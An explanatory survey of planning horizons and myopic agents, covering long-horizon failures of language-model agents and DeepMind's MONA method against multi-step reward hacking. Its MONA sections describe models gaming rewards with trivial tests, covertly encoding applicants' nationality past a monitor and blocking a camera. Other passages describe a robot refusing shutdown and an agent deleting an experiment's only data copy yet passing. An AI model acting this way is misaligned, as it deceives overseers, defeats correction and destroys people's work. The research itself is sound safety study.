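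Suppose an agent plans k steps ahead, including a response to anything that might happen, and uses its value estimates for the states where the plan ends. It carries out the whole plan before making another. Errors in these estimates then affect only one decision in every k steps, and discounting reduces their effect, so the loss is at most 2γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ). In *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) proved a guarantee of this form and constructed a problem in which a one-step agent loses an amount proportional to γε/(1 − γ). The table uses the robot's error of 0.14 and γ = 0.9.

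| Steps planned | Largest possible loss | Action sequences, with three actions per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.52 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 243 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 3.5 billion |

An agent that replans after every step has a weaker bound, 2γᵏε/(1 − γ), because every decision depends on the estimates again. For ten steps, the bound is 0.98.

In tasks with a fixed number of steps, errors can also build up as the agent calculates its values backwards from the end. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) shows that if a task has H steps, the agent looks h steps ahead, and each value update adds an error of up to ε, then the loss is at most 2Hε/h. For a 100-step task with an error of up to 0.1 per update, looking ten steps ahead instead of one reduces this bound from 20 to 2.

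These guarantees assume that the agent can predict what its actions will do. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) analyzes the case where those predictions contain errors. In that case, looking further ahead makes the agent depend less on its value function and more on its model of the environment.

### Values from an agent that acts at random

Even a very bad policy can have values that are good enough for choosing greedily. If the can-collecting robot chose all its actions at random, its expected total would be 11.1 from a high battery and 9.4 from a low one. These are about 3 below the optimal values, an error roughly twenty times as large as the one that made the robot wait forever. Yet a robot that chooses greedily using these values follows the optimal policy, searching on a high battery and recharging on a low one. This works because a better position helps even an agent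 that acts at random, so a high battery still has a higher value than a low one.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) tested how often this happens. The researchers built a benchmark of 155 environments from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of other video games and 33 grid worlds. Actions had predictable results, and episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps. For each environment, they calculated the random policy's values exactly and checked whether acting greedily on those values was optimal. They also trained agents for five million steps with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm.

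| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice on random values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Greedy choice on random values is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

The greedy choice was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments (67%) and in 80 of the 95 that PPO solved (84%). In nearly all the others, a few steps of lookahead made it optimal.

But an agent usually has to estimate the random policy's values by trying things out. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simple method for this. At each step, the agent tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m runs of random actions, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result. If there are A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is the smallest possible value of

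$$H = k + \log_A m$$

where m is large enough for the method to find the optimal policy at least half the time. For example, with four actions, a search of one step followed by 64 random runs gives an effective horizon of 1 + 3 = 4. It takes as many runs as trying every sequence of four actions once.

The effective horizon can be much shorter than the delay before a reward. Suppose every correct action earns 1, but the agent receives the total only at the end of the episode. Random runs reach the end, so they score higher on average after a correct first action, and the effective horizon stays short. If only one exact sequence earns anything, the effective horizon is about as long as the task. With four actions and ten steps, a random run after the correct first action succeeds on average once in 262,144 tries. Choosing greedily on the exact values is still optimal, but the agent can hardly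 estimate them.

Across the benchmark, the effective horizon correctly predicted 86% of the time whether PPO would find an optimal policy. It was worse at predicting how much reward shaping would help. Its correlation with the actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, another standard algorithm. An older measure reached 0.70 for DQN. The effective horizon also doesn't capture an agent's ability to apply what it learns in one state to similar ones.

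In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with a 25% chance at each step that the environment would repeat the previous action. Choosing greedily on the random policy's values achieved at least 95% of the optimal return in more than half of the 155 environments, and a few steps of lookahead were enough in many more. They also built a learning algorithm that explores only at random and looks only a few steps ahead. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed.

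These results suggest that many standard benchmarks don't require much search. They are less informative about tasks such as running a company, where random actions would almost never lead to success and so wouldn't help much in identifying the best first step.

### When random values mislead

The random policy's value function underestimates opportunities that require skill. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, give the example of a mountain race. A runner can take a forest path, which gives her a 75% chance of winning whatever she does next, or a ridge path, which leads to a fork. One branch guarantees a win and the other ends in a chasm. If she chose at random at the fork, the ridge path would give her a 50% chance of winning, so if she chooses greedily using the random policy's values, she takes the forest path. But she would choose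 correctly at the fork, so her chance of winning by the ridge path is 100%.

Either looking one step further or training would solve the problem. Karwowski and Douglas study models that predict which action a successful agent would take. A model that starts from random behaviour takes the ridge 40% of the time, because its predictions are based on random later choices. As it retrains on its own behaviour, its predictions come to reflect that it always chooses correctly at the fork, and after ten rounds it takes the ridge about 90% of the time. They prove that such retraining eventually leads to an optimal policy, which accounts for later choices without searching through them, if the model starts with some chance of taking every action.

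In some problems, the values of a random policy can't mislead in this way. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks in which actions have predictable results, different choices never lead back to the same state, and the final result is either right or wrong. The random policy's value for an action is then the probability that random choices would end in a right answer. If this is above zero, a right answer is still possible, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest value never loses its last chance of success. The mountain race doesn't meet these conditions, because the result of taking the forest path depends on luck.

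Mathematical problems fit the description if each piece of text that a language model writes counts as an action. Using a method based on the theorem, He and colleagues trained language models. On three sets of competition problems, the method raised the success rate on a single attempt by 8.2 percentage points over existing methods, and the rate of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts by 16.8 points. The method starts from a model that already writes sensible text and uses that model's parameters to represent the values, so the results don't show that random text is a useful guide to mathematics. It also chooses actions with some randomness to keep the solutions varied, so the proof for purely greedy choice doesn't apply exactly.

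A value estimate from a more successful policy can even be a worse guide than one from a random policy. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) describes a method that adds part of an estimated value to each reward and shortens the agent's horizon to match. In the paper's example, an agent on a line can get a small reward nearby on the left, but does better in the long run by going right. A myopic policy collects more than a random one from the starting point. But the random policy's values rise and fall along the line much as the optimal values do, so an agent using them finds the best policy with half the original discount factor, while an agent using the myopic policy's values doesn't. The method therefore relies heavily on the estimate early in training, then lengthens the horizon as the agent gains experience.

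### When planning further ahead makes things worse

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang et al., 2015) showed that a longer planning horizon can lead to worse decisions when the agent has learned its model from limited data. Suppose an action has a 20% chance of reaching a valuable state, but reached it in three of the agent's first five tries. A myopic agent ignores the value of the next state, so the resulting overestimate doesn't affect it. An agent with a long horizon may build its whole plan around that overestimate.

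Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits accidents in its data. At γ = 0, if no two actions tie for the highest immediate reward, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the agent believes about how its actions change the state. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some beliefs, so there are more ways for a mistaken belief to lead the agent to a bad one. For 10 states with two actions each, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal at a high enough γ.

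A proven upper bound on the agent's loss has two parts. One comes from ignoring later rewards and falls to zero as the planning discount factor approaches the true one. The other comes from errors in the model, and it grows with the planning discount factor but shrinks as the agent collects more data. The best planning discount factor is usually between zero and the true one, and it rises with the amount of data.

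The main experiment used 1,000 random problems with 10 states, two actions per state and a true discount factor of 0.99. The agent learned a model of each problem from between 5 and 50 short runs. The best discount factor for planning rose with the number of runs, but on average it stayed well below 0.99 even with 50 runs. Each action in these problems can lead to any of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice fade quickly and planning over a short horizon loses little. The benefit of a short horizon could be much smaller in a task with long chains of necessary steps.

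A similar pattern appeared with a planner that knew the rules of its environment but could simulate only a limited number of futures. The task was to collect rock samples, and episodes usually took hundreds of steps. The planner earned the most reward at an intermediate planning depth of at most 20 steps, and the best depth rose as the number of simulations increased from 5,000 to 100,000.

A designer can choose the horizon by testing planning discount factors on data that the agent did not use to build its model. Jiang and colleagues found that this came close to the best fixed choice at every amount of data. The right horizon may also vary within a task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns where its model is unreliable and plans fewer steps ahead in those states, which made learning considerably more efficient in the paper's experiments.

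### Short search and long-range behaviour

The number of steps an agent searches can therefore differ greatly from the number that affect its choice. Suppose someone offers the can-collecting robot five cans if it lets itself be switched off for good. A myopic robot with a high battery accepts, because a search brings in only two cans on average. A robot that uses the optimal values scores the offer at 5, since being off is worth nothing, and searching at 13.8. Although it looks only one step ahead and nobody programmed it to avoid being switched off, it refuses, just as a robot that planned hundreds of steps ahead would.

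An agent may not have a separate value function. Training for long-run reward can produce a policy that maps situations directly to actions, without search. Either way, whether the agent behaves like a long-range planner depends on which consequences shaped its training or the score it uses to choose actions.

A stored plan can still differ from a fresh one when circumstances change. If the charger breaks, a robot that knows this and plans ahead will stop going there, while one that relies on old values will keep trying to recharge until learning corrects them. Testing an agent only in familiar situations may not reveal which kind it is, because both kinds make the same choices there.

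## Step-by-step choice and decomposition in language-model agents

A language-model agent usually works in a loop. The model reads the task and the history so far, writes some reasoning, and picks an action, such as running a command. A program then carries out the action and adds the result to the history. The model commits to one action at a time but, like the can-collecting robot, may still take later consequences into account.

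Language-model agents have often failed at long tasks even when they could do each step separately. Researchers offer three main explanations:

- Poor planning: the agent chooses steps that look good now but leave it in a bad position.
- Compounding errors: the agent has a good plan but sometimes makes a mistake in carrying it out, and a longer task gives it more chances to do so.
- Lost context: the agent overlooks or forgets something from earlier in the task.

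Looking ahead should help with poor planning, checking every step should help with compounding errors, and better notes or shorter histories should help with lost context.

### Reasoning as a greedy policy

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes agents' failures to poor planning. It models step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy that picks the highest-scoring action at each step. The score might be, for example, how plausible the action looks as the next step.

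They prove that the loss from such a policy can be arbitrarily large, as it could be for the myopic agent in the earlier choice between A and B. If the score ranks action a above action b, they can construct an environment in which neither action earns anything immediately, but b leads to a reward of M on the next step and a leads to nothing.

A wider search doesn't solve the problem. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, those with the highest total scores so far, and drops the rest. If it keeps eight, and nine useless first actions score higher than the only good one, it drops the good one before exploring the actions that could follow it.

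In the same environment, an agent that looks one step past its current action sees the reward of M and chooses b. But an agent that looks ahead can still miss a reward that arrives later than it looks. Suppose a task has 101 steps and the agent adds up the rewards on the next four. If the reward for each good decision arrives on the fifth step, the agent can miss 20 rewards in a row.

The proof fixes the score first and then constructs an environment where it misleads. The score need not contain any information about later rewards. If it were each action's true long-run value, it would rank b first and the greedy agent would be optimal. The proposition therefore shows that no fixed score works in every environment, but it does not show how often a language model's judgment misleads it. The comparison with lookahead is also uneven, because the lookahead agent sees the true rewards while the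 greedy agent sees only the score.

### Traps in a knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues tested their account on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, places and things. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, an agent should follow the link to the director and then the one to the birthplace. A link to the filming location may look more relevant because the question asks for a place, but it leads away from the answer. Each agent received a part of the graph that always contained a path to the answer, so its failures couldn't be due to missing facts.

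Their own method, FLARE, adds a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. Before each action, it does the following:

1. The language model proposes up to eight actions in each state it considers.
2. The method simulates 16 possible futures of up to three steps, concentrating on actions that have scored well or that it has rarely tried.
3. The model compares whole futures and scores them. If a future closely resembles one it has already judged, the method reuses the old score.
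4. Each action's value is the average score of the futures that include it.
5. The agent takes the first action with the highest value, then plans again from the new state.

The table compares four strategies. "Single step" is the greedy policy, and "lookahead" follows each option for two steps. A trap is an action that has one of the best immediate scores but leads to a much worse position, such as one from which the agent can't reach the answer. The accuracy figures are averages over four models and two agent frameworks on the ComplexWebQuestions dataset.

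| Strategy | Fell into a trap on the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The different strategies performed equally well when Wang and colleagues forced agents to start with a correct step, and all of them failed when the forced first step was a trap. This is good evidence that the first choice caused most of the difference between the strategies. The trap rates are less informative because a trap has a high immediate score by definition, so an agent that follows that score will often choose one.

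FLARE also helped small models compete with larger ones, with Llama 3.1 8B outscoring single-step GPT-4o in five of six comparisons. But Wang and colleagues ran their main diagnosis on this small model, and all four models they tested date from 2024. The paths were also short, typically two to four links in ComplexWebQuestions, so the experiment tested foresight over a few steps, not over a day-long task.

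They also tested agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator where a wrong action can make success impossible. An agent that reasoned and acted one step at a time succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without a tree search, a difference of less than one task out of the 200 tested. Training apparently gave this agent about as much useful foresight as FLARE got from searching. Developers now train most leading models by reinforcement learning, so a result about step-by-step reasoning without such training may not apply to them.

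### Settling on an option too early

An agent can also be greedy by ignoring the value of information. In a bandit problem, it repeatedly chooses among several buttons with unknown average payoffs. Pressing a button doesn't change what any button will pay later, but it helps the agent estimate that button's average payoff. If the agent always presses the button that has paid best so far, it may never discover a better one.

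Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave such problems to three sizes of the open model Gemma 2. With ten buttons and 50 turns, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. With 20 buttons, even the largest tried only 45%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten turns. Without written reasoning, all three tried only a quarter of the ten buttons.

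The largest model often calculated the right choice but did not make it. Schmied and colleagues asked it to apply a standard algorithm called UCB, which adds a bonus to the average payoff of buttons the agent has rarely pressed. The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the one that had scored best among those it had tried.

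Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning reduced the problem but didn't remove it. After 30,000 training updates, the share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points, and its regret fell. An extra reward during training for pressing untried buttons helped more, raising the share from 50% to 70%. Similar training also raised the model's average tic-tac-toe result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 is a loss, and taught it to draw against a strong search program.

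The remedies didn't require the model to search over future turns. UCB is a local rule because it picks the button with the highest current score, and the bonus makes that score reflect the value of learning. When Schmied and colleagues made the largest model try every button first, it came close to matching UCB, so its main weakness was a failure to explore rather than an inability to use what it had learned. These were small and medium-sized models, so the results don't show how current frontier models explore.

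### How small errors add up

An agent with a perfect plan can still fail by making mistakes as it carries the plan out. If it completes each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and can't recover from an error, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. For a task of 1,000 steps, that chance is about 0.004% when each step is 99% reliable, about 37% at 99.9%, and about 90% at 99.99%.

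Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task that an agent can complete with probability s:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a 50% chance of success, the longest feasible task, H, is about 69 steps at 99% per-step reliability, 690 at 99.9% and 6,900 at 99.99%. Improving reliability from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the feasible task about ten times longer, though it raises the score on a single-step test by only 0.9 percentage points.

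The formula does not measure whether the plan is good. It also overestimates the difficulty of tasks where the agent can notice and repair mistakes, and underestimates it where one mistake makes others more likely.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how far an agent can get by dividing its work. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier experiments had asked one model to write out the whole solution, and the success rate fell to almost zero beyond five or six disks.

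MAKER uses a separate language model call for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the program passes to the next call. The input therefore doesn't grow as moves accumulate, and the model never has to work from a record of thousands of earlier moves.

To correct errors, MAKER asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it leads every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the accepted answer is right with probability

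$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The table applies this to 1,048,575 moves, with votes that are right 99.9% of the time and errors that are independent.

| Lead required | Chance of completing every move correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. The model solved the puzzle without error in at least three million calls.

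Dividing the task this finely matters because the voting works only if correct answers match. By the paper's formulas, if each call had to produce 10,000 moves at 99.9% reliability per move, the expected cost would be more than 10,000 times higher, because hardly any answer would be entirely correct. With one move per call, cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves.

Errors also need to be independent across votes. If the model always made the same mistake in one position, more votes would only confirm it. MAKER reduces this risk by discarding answers that are unusually long or badly formatted, because such answers were more often wrong. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

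Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that this tests execution rather than insight, because every call received a strategy that determines the right move from the current position. The strategy already contains the plan, much as the optimal values did for the robot. Wang and colleagues' proposition doesn't apply here, since the agent isn't guided by a score that ignores the future. The result shows that an agent with no memory or foresight of its own can complete a very long task if someone provides a correct rule and a complete description of the current state.

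Many useful tasks don't come with either. A software project may need a design before anyone can divide it into steps, and the right design may depend on problems that appear later. Subtasks can also affect one another through the states they leave behind, as in the room with two doors. In preliminary tests, Meyerson and colleagues had agents propose and vote on ways to divide the multiplication of large numbers into steps. They reported promising results, but well-known ways to divide multiplication already exist.

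### Past mistakes and long histories

Because MAKER removes the history and corrects errors at the same time, its success doesn't show which change mattered more. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

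Most models did the first step almost perfectly when they answered without written reasoning. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on, so a constant error rate couldn't explain the result.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced all earlier answers in the history with correct ones, so any remaining decline had to come from the history's length. Smaller models were still less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect. When the researchers put more mistakes into the models' earlier answers, accuracy fell further, even in the large models, perhaps because training on text teaches models to continue a pattern.

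Models in the Qwen3 family that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single response. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and no more than six for several large models that answered directly. Majority voting did little to increase the number of steps models could complete in one response, whereas MAKER votes after each move, which corrects an error before it can affect the next move.

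Other work points to lost context as a separate problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, notes that the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can read at once, and what a system remembers can vary independently. For example, a program can get a model through a long task by repeatedly summarising the model's progress. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites experiments in which web-browsing agents succeeded 40% to 50% of the time on short versions of a task, but less than 10% of the time when the same task came after a long history. The necessary information was still in the text they received.

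In real work, the causes are harder to separate. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues had people find the first mistake in 2,518 recorded runs of agents doing software engineering, computer tasks and scientific analysis. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. This solved the immediate problem, and the run passed its test.

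Agents completed the task only 30.5% of the time after a first mistake. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong, whereas the simple formula assumes that errors are independent. Failed commands were the most common mistakes, but they usually followed from an earlier error in reasoning or planning, which supports Wang and colleagues' emphasis on early choices. However, a language model classified the mistakes by type, and a second model's classifications matched only moderately well. Errors could also cluster because some parts of a task are harder, so the figures don't prove that one mistake causes the next.

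The experiments differ in how well they can distinguish the explanations:

| Evidence | What the researchers controlled | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' forced first steps | Whether the first choice was good | How much an early planning error costs |
| Sinha and colleagues' edited histories | The plan, the length of the history and the errors in it | Whether length or past errors reduce accuracy |
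| Meyerson and colleagues' separate calls | The plan, the history and error correction | That a good plan, short histories and voting are enough together |
| Rahman and colleagues' recorded runs | Nothing during the runs | Where failures begin and how often agents recover |

### Long tasks in late 2026

The best agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so claims that language models can't sustain long work are out of date. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Newer models have longer horizons.

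The exact time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, although the rate of growth hardly changed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30, while difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Raising the horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore a much bigger achievement than raising it from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases.

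Time horizons also don't show how a model succeeds. A day of programming can involve hundreds of actions, and an agent that could never recover from a mistake would have to get about 99.9% of actions right to complete 690 of them half the time. But programmers' tools report many errors immediately. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often failed to notice their own mistakes but recovered because of this feedback. Agents on general computer tasks noticed more of their mistakes but got stuck, because the environment gave them less information about how to fix them.

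METR extended its measurements to longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation may involve planning, but it also requires taste and an understanding of what researchers need, so this task doesn't test foresight alone.

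Simulated businesses more closely resemble the sequential decisions in the earlier sections, because buying stock or lowering a price today affects later profits. *Business Arena* (2026) accepts that frontier models can work coherently through long tasks, but points out that most tests have a correct answer and an environment that doesn't change while the agent works.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested five language-model agents, each managing 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Four of them did worse than a simple program with fixed rules for managing stock. Such rules can work well without search because a sensible reorder level already allows for future demand. The result shows that a general-purpose agent can lose to a good local rule in a narrow task, although a restocking rule can't be used for other tasks, such as writing software.

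Profits in these simulations also depend on skills other than long-range planning. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), eight models took turns running a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days, trading with firms run by other agents. The leading models charged higher prices, and the best one also paid far less for its supplies. An agent could gain much of this price advantage by negotiating each deal well.

*YC-Bench* (2026) tests memory more directly. Agents run a start-up for a simulated year but can see only the last 20 turns, so they have to write down anything they will need later, such as which clients have cheated them. Most of the models went bankrupt. Since every agent had the same short window, the result doesn't show how many would have avoided bankruptcy with the full history. *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival simulation, found a similar weakness in agents that had read the instructions early on.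 Most eventually recovered when an error message appeared, but they often left out preparations or final steps when nothing reminded them. A visible progress counter seemed to help.

These simulations mostly compare different models, or a model with a fixed rule. A more informative test would run the same frontier agent on the same long task, first with an expert's plan, then with each mistake corrected as it happens, and then with a short summary in place of the full history. The change that helped most would point to the main cause of failure. Comparing the agent with a version that divided the task among separate calls would also show whether decomposition still works when the agent has to find the steps itself.

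## Training an agent to optimise one step at a time

The language model in MAKER could choose one move at a time because every call came with a strategy that contained the plan. Developers can also supply foresight during training by having an overseer rate how useful each step seems for the future. Training then reinforces the step according to that rating, whatever happens afterwards.

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents. An approval-directed agent picks the action its overseer would rate most highly after careful thought, whereas a goal-directed agent picks the action it expects to produce the best outcome. Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents*, copied on the explanatory website Arbital, begins with the concern that if machines as smart as people pursue their own objectives, those objectives may shape the future as much as people's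 do. Christiano argued that an overseer would need extraordinary intelligence to judge whole futures, but much less to judge the next action.

In process-based feedback, an overseer rates the steps a model takes to reach an answer, much as a teacher gives marks for working. This feedback alone doesn't make the model optimise one step at a time. If training still credits each step with later rewards, the model learns steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, and cheating may be the best way to get that score.

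### Cutting the link to later rewards

In *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind remove that credit for later rewards. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions that its designers don't want, at least two of which are needed to get the reward. They think this is harder to detect than a single bad action because early steps can interfere with how people evaluate later ones.

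Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by the discounted total of all the rewards from then on. MONA scores the action at step i by two numbers that both belong to that step:

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

The first is the immediate reward from the task. The second is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved the agent's prospects. All the foresight comes from this estimate, which works like the shaped rewards and value functions described earlier.

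During training, the agent still works through the whole task. The training program then cuts the record into single steps and treats each one as a complete episode. A reward on the second step can therefore reinforce the second action but not the first.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent choosing an action under ordinary training has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while under MONA its incentive covers only the state that the action produces and the reward and approval for that step. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not by setting up a deception to gain reward in later steps. The theorem is about what training rewards, and a model may end up with different goals.

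The method was tested on three tasks. In each, the two kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in how many earlier steps each reward was credited to.

### Writing tests that are too easy

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, solved programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests, then wrote code and received a reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed. A second copy of Gemini rated whether the tests were correct, but not how thoroughly they covered the problem. The model could therefore cheat by writing correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer.

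Suppose a set of correct tests earns a reward of 0.1, whether it is easy or thorough, and the model's code passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the easy tests with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and the thorough ones with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, so it teaches the model to write easy tests. MONA credits both with 0.1, so it gives the model no incentive to favour either kind.

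The researchers trained the model ten times with each method on 649 problems and evaluated it on another 500. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests and code that did little more than pass them. It scored well on its own tests but badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the separate ones. The MONA models also wrote some easy tests during training but didn't learn to rely on them.

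Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers had to make it worse before they could improve it. They did this by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this probably affected what it explored and learned.

### Hiding information in a loan decision

In the second task, the same model assessed invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Another model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

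The researchers built the data so that a model would earn more reward by cheating, which meant deciding by an applicant's nationality. Nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
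|---|---|---|
| Decisions that earned the reward | nearly all | about 70% |
| Average penalty for mentioning nationality (maximum 1) | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Effect of changing only the applicant's nationality | much lower score | almost none |

The ordinary model had learned to pass on the applicant's nationality indirectly, in a way the monitor missed. The MONA model came close to the best score available without that information. Its training gave it no incentive to include nationality in its summaries, because the reward for the loan decision never reinforced the summary. The ordinary model would have looked better to anyone who considered only rewards and penalties.

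The researchers later found that in one experiment they had accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model gained reward for mentioning nationality. The results were almost the same, so the penalty may not be what taught the model to hide the information. The researchers suspect that the model's earlier safety training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality openly. A model may therefore learn to conceal its reasons even when nobody trains it against a monitor.

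### Blocking the camera

The third task did not use a language model. An agent on a four-by-four grid earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. The researchers wanted it to push in one box, after which a camera would detect the box and end the task. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. If pushing in one box took 10 steps and blocking the camera and pushing in both took 25, the agent would earn 0.90 for the intended behaviour and 1.75 for blocking the camera.

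The approval reward was the value function of a policy that pushed in only one box. A fully myopic agent trained with this reward didn't learn to block the camera. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to cheat.

They then added random errors to the approval. The less accurate the approval was, the further ahead the agent had to look to do the task well. Even with large errors, the agent got good results without cheating at some horizons. But a developer would find it hard to pick such a horizon for a real task, because the safe length depends on how many steps the cheat takes. When the agent needed three boxes to block the camera instead of one, it could safely look further ahead.

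The researchers also trained neural networks on this task with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data the researchers released. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. In one of the three ordinary training runs, the agent never learned to cheat, so the 91.5% probably describes a single run rather than the average.

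To test whether MONA worked only because the agent never discovered the trick, the researchers started with an agent that always cheated. Training with MONA stopped the cheating in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the intended behaviour.

### Approval must not depend on results

The overseer has to rate an action by how promising it looks, without checking the outcome. If the rating depends on the outcome, whatever raises the final reward also raises the rating, and the agent again has a reason to cheat over several steps.

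Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval, instead of having a model judge the summary. The agent still optimised one step at a time, but it learned to write summaries that conveyed the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy, and the decisions once again changed when the researchers changed the nationality.

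They describe six ways to produce approval, listed here roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer rates an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Rules out actions whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it would come from cheating |
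| Finishes the task in the agent's place and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a cheat |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation and uses the result | The agent can learn any cheat that works in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and uses the result | This is the same as ordinary training |

The first two methods differ in whose later choices the overseer considers when rating a step. In the mountain race, an overseer using the first method, who would have to guess at the fork, rates the ridge path at only 50% and the forest path at 75%, so the agent learns to take the forest path. Under the second method, an overseer who expects the agent to choose correctly at the fork rates the ridge path at 100%. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments with language models.

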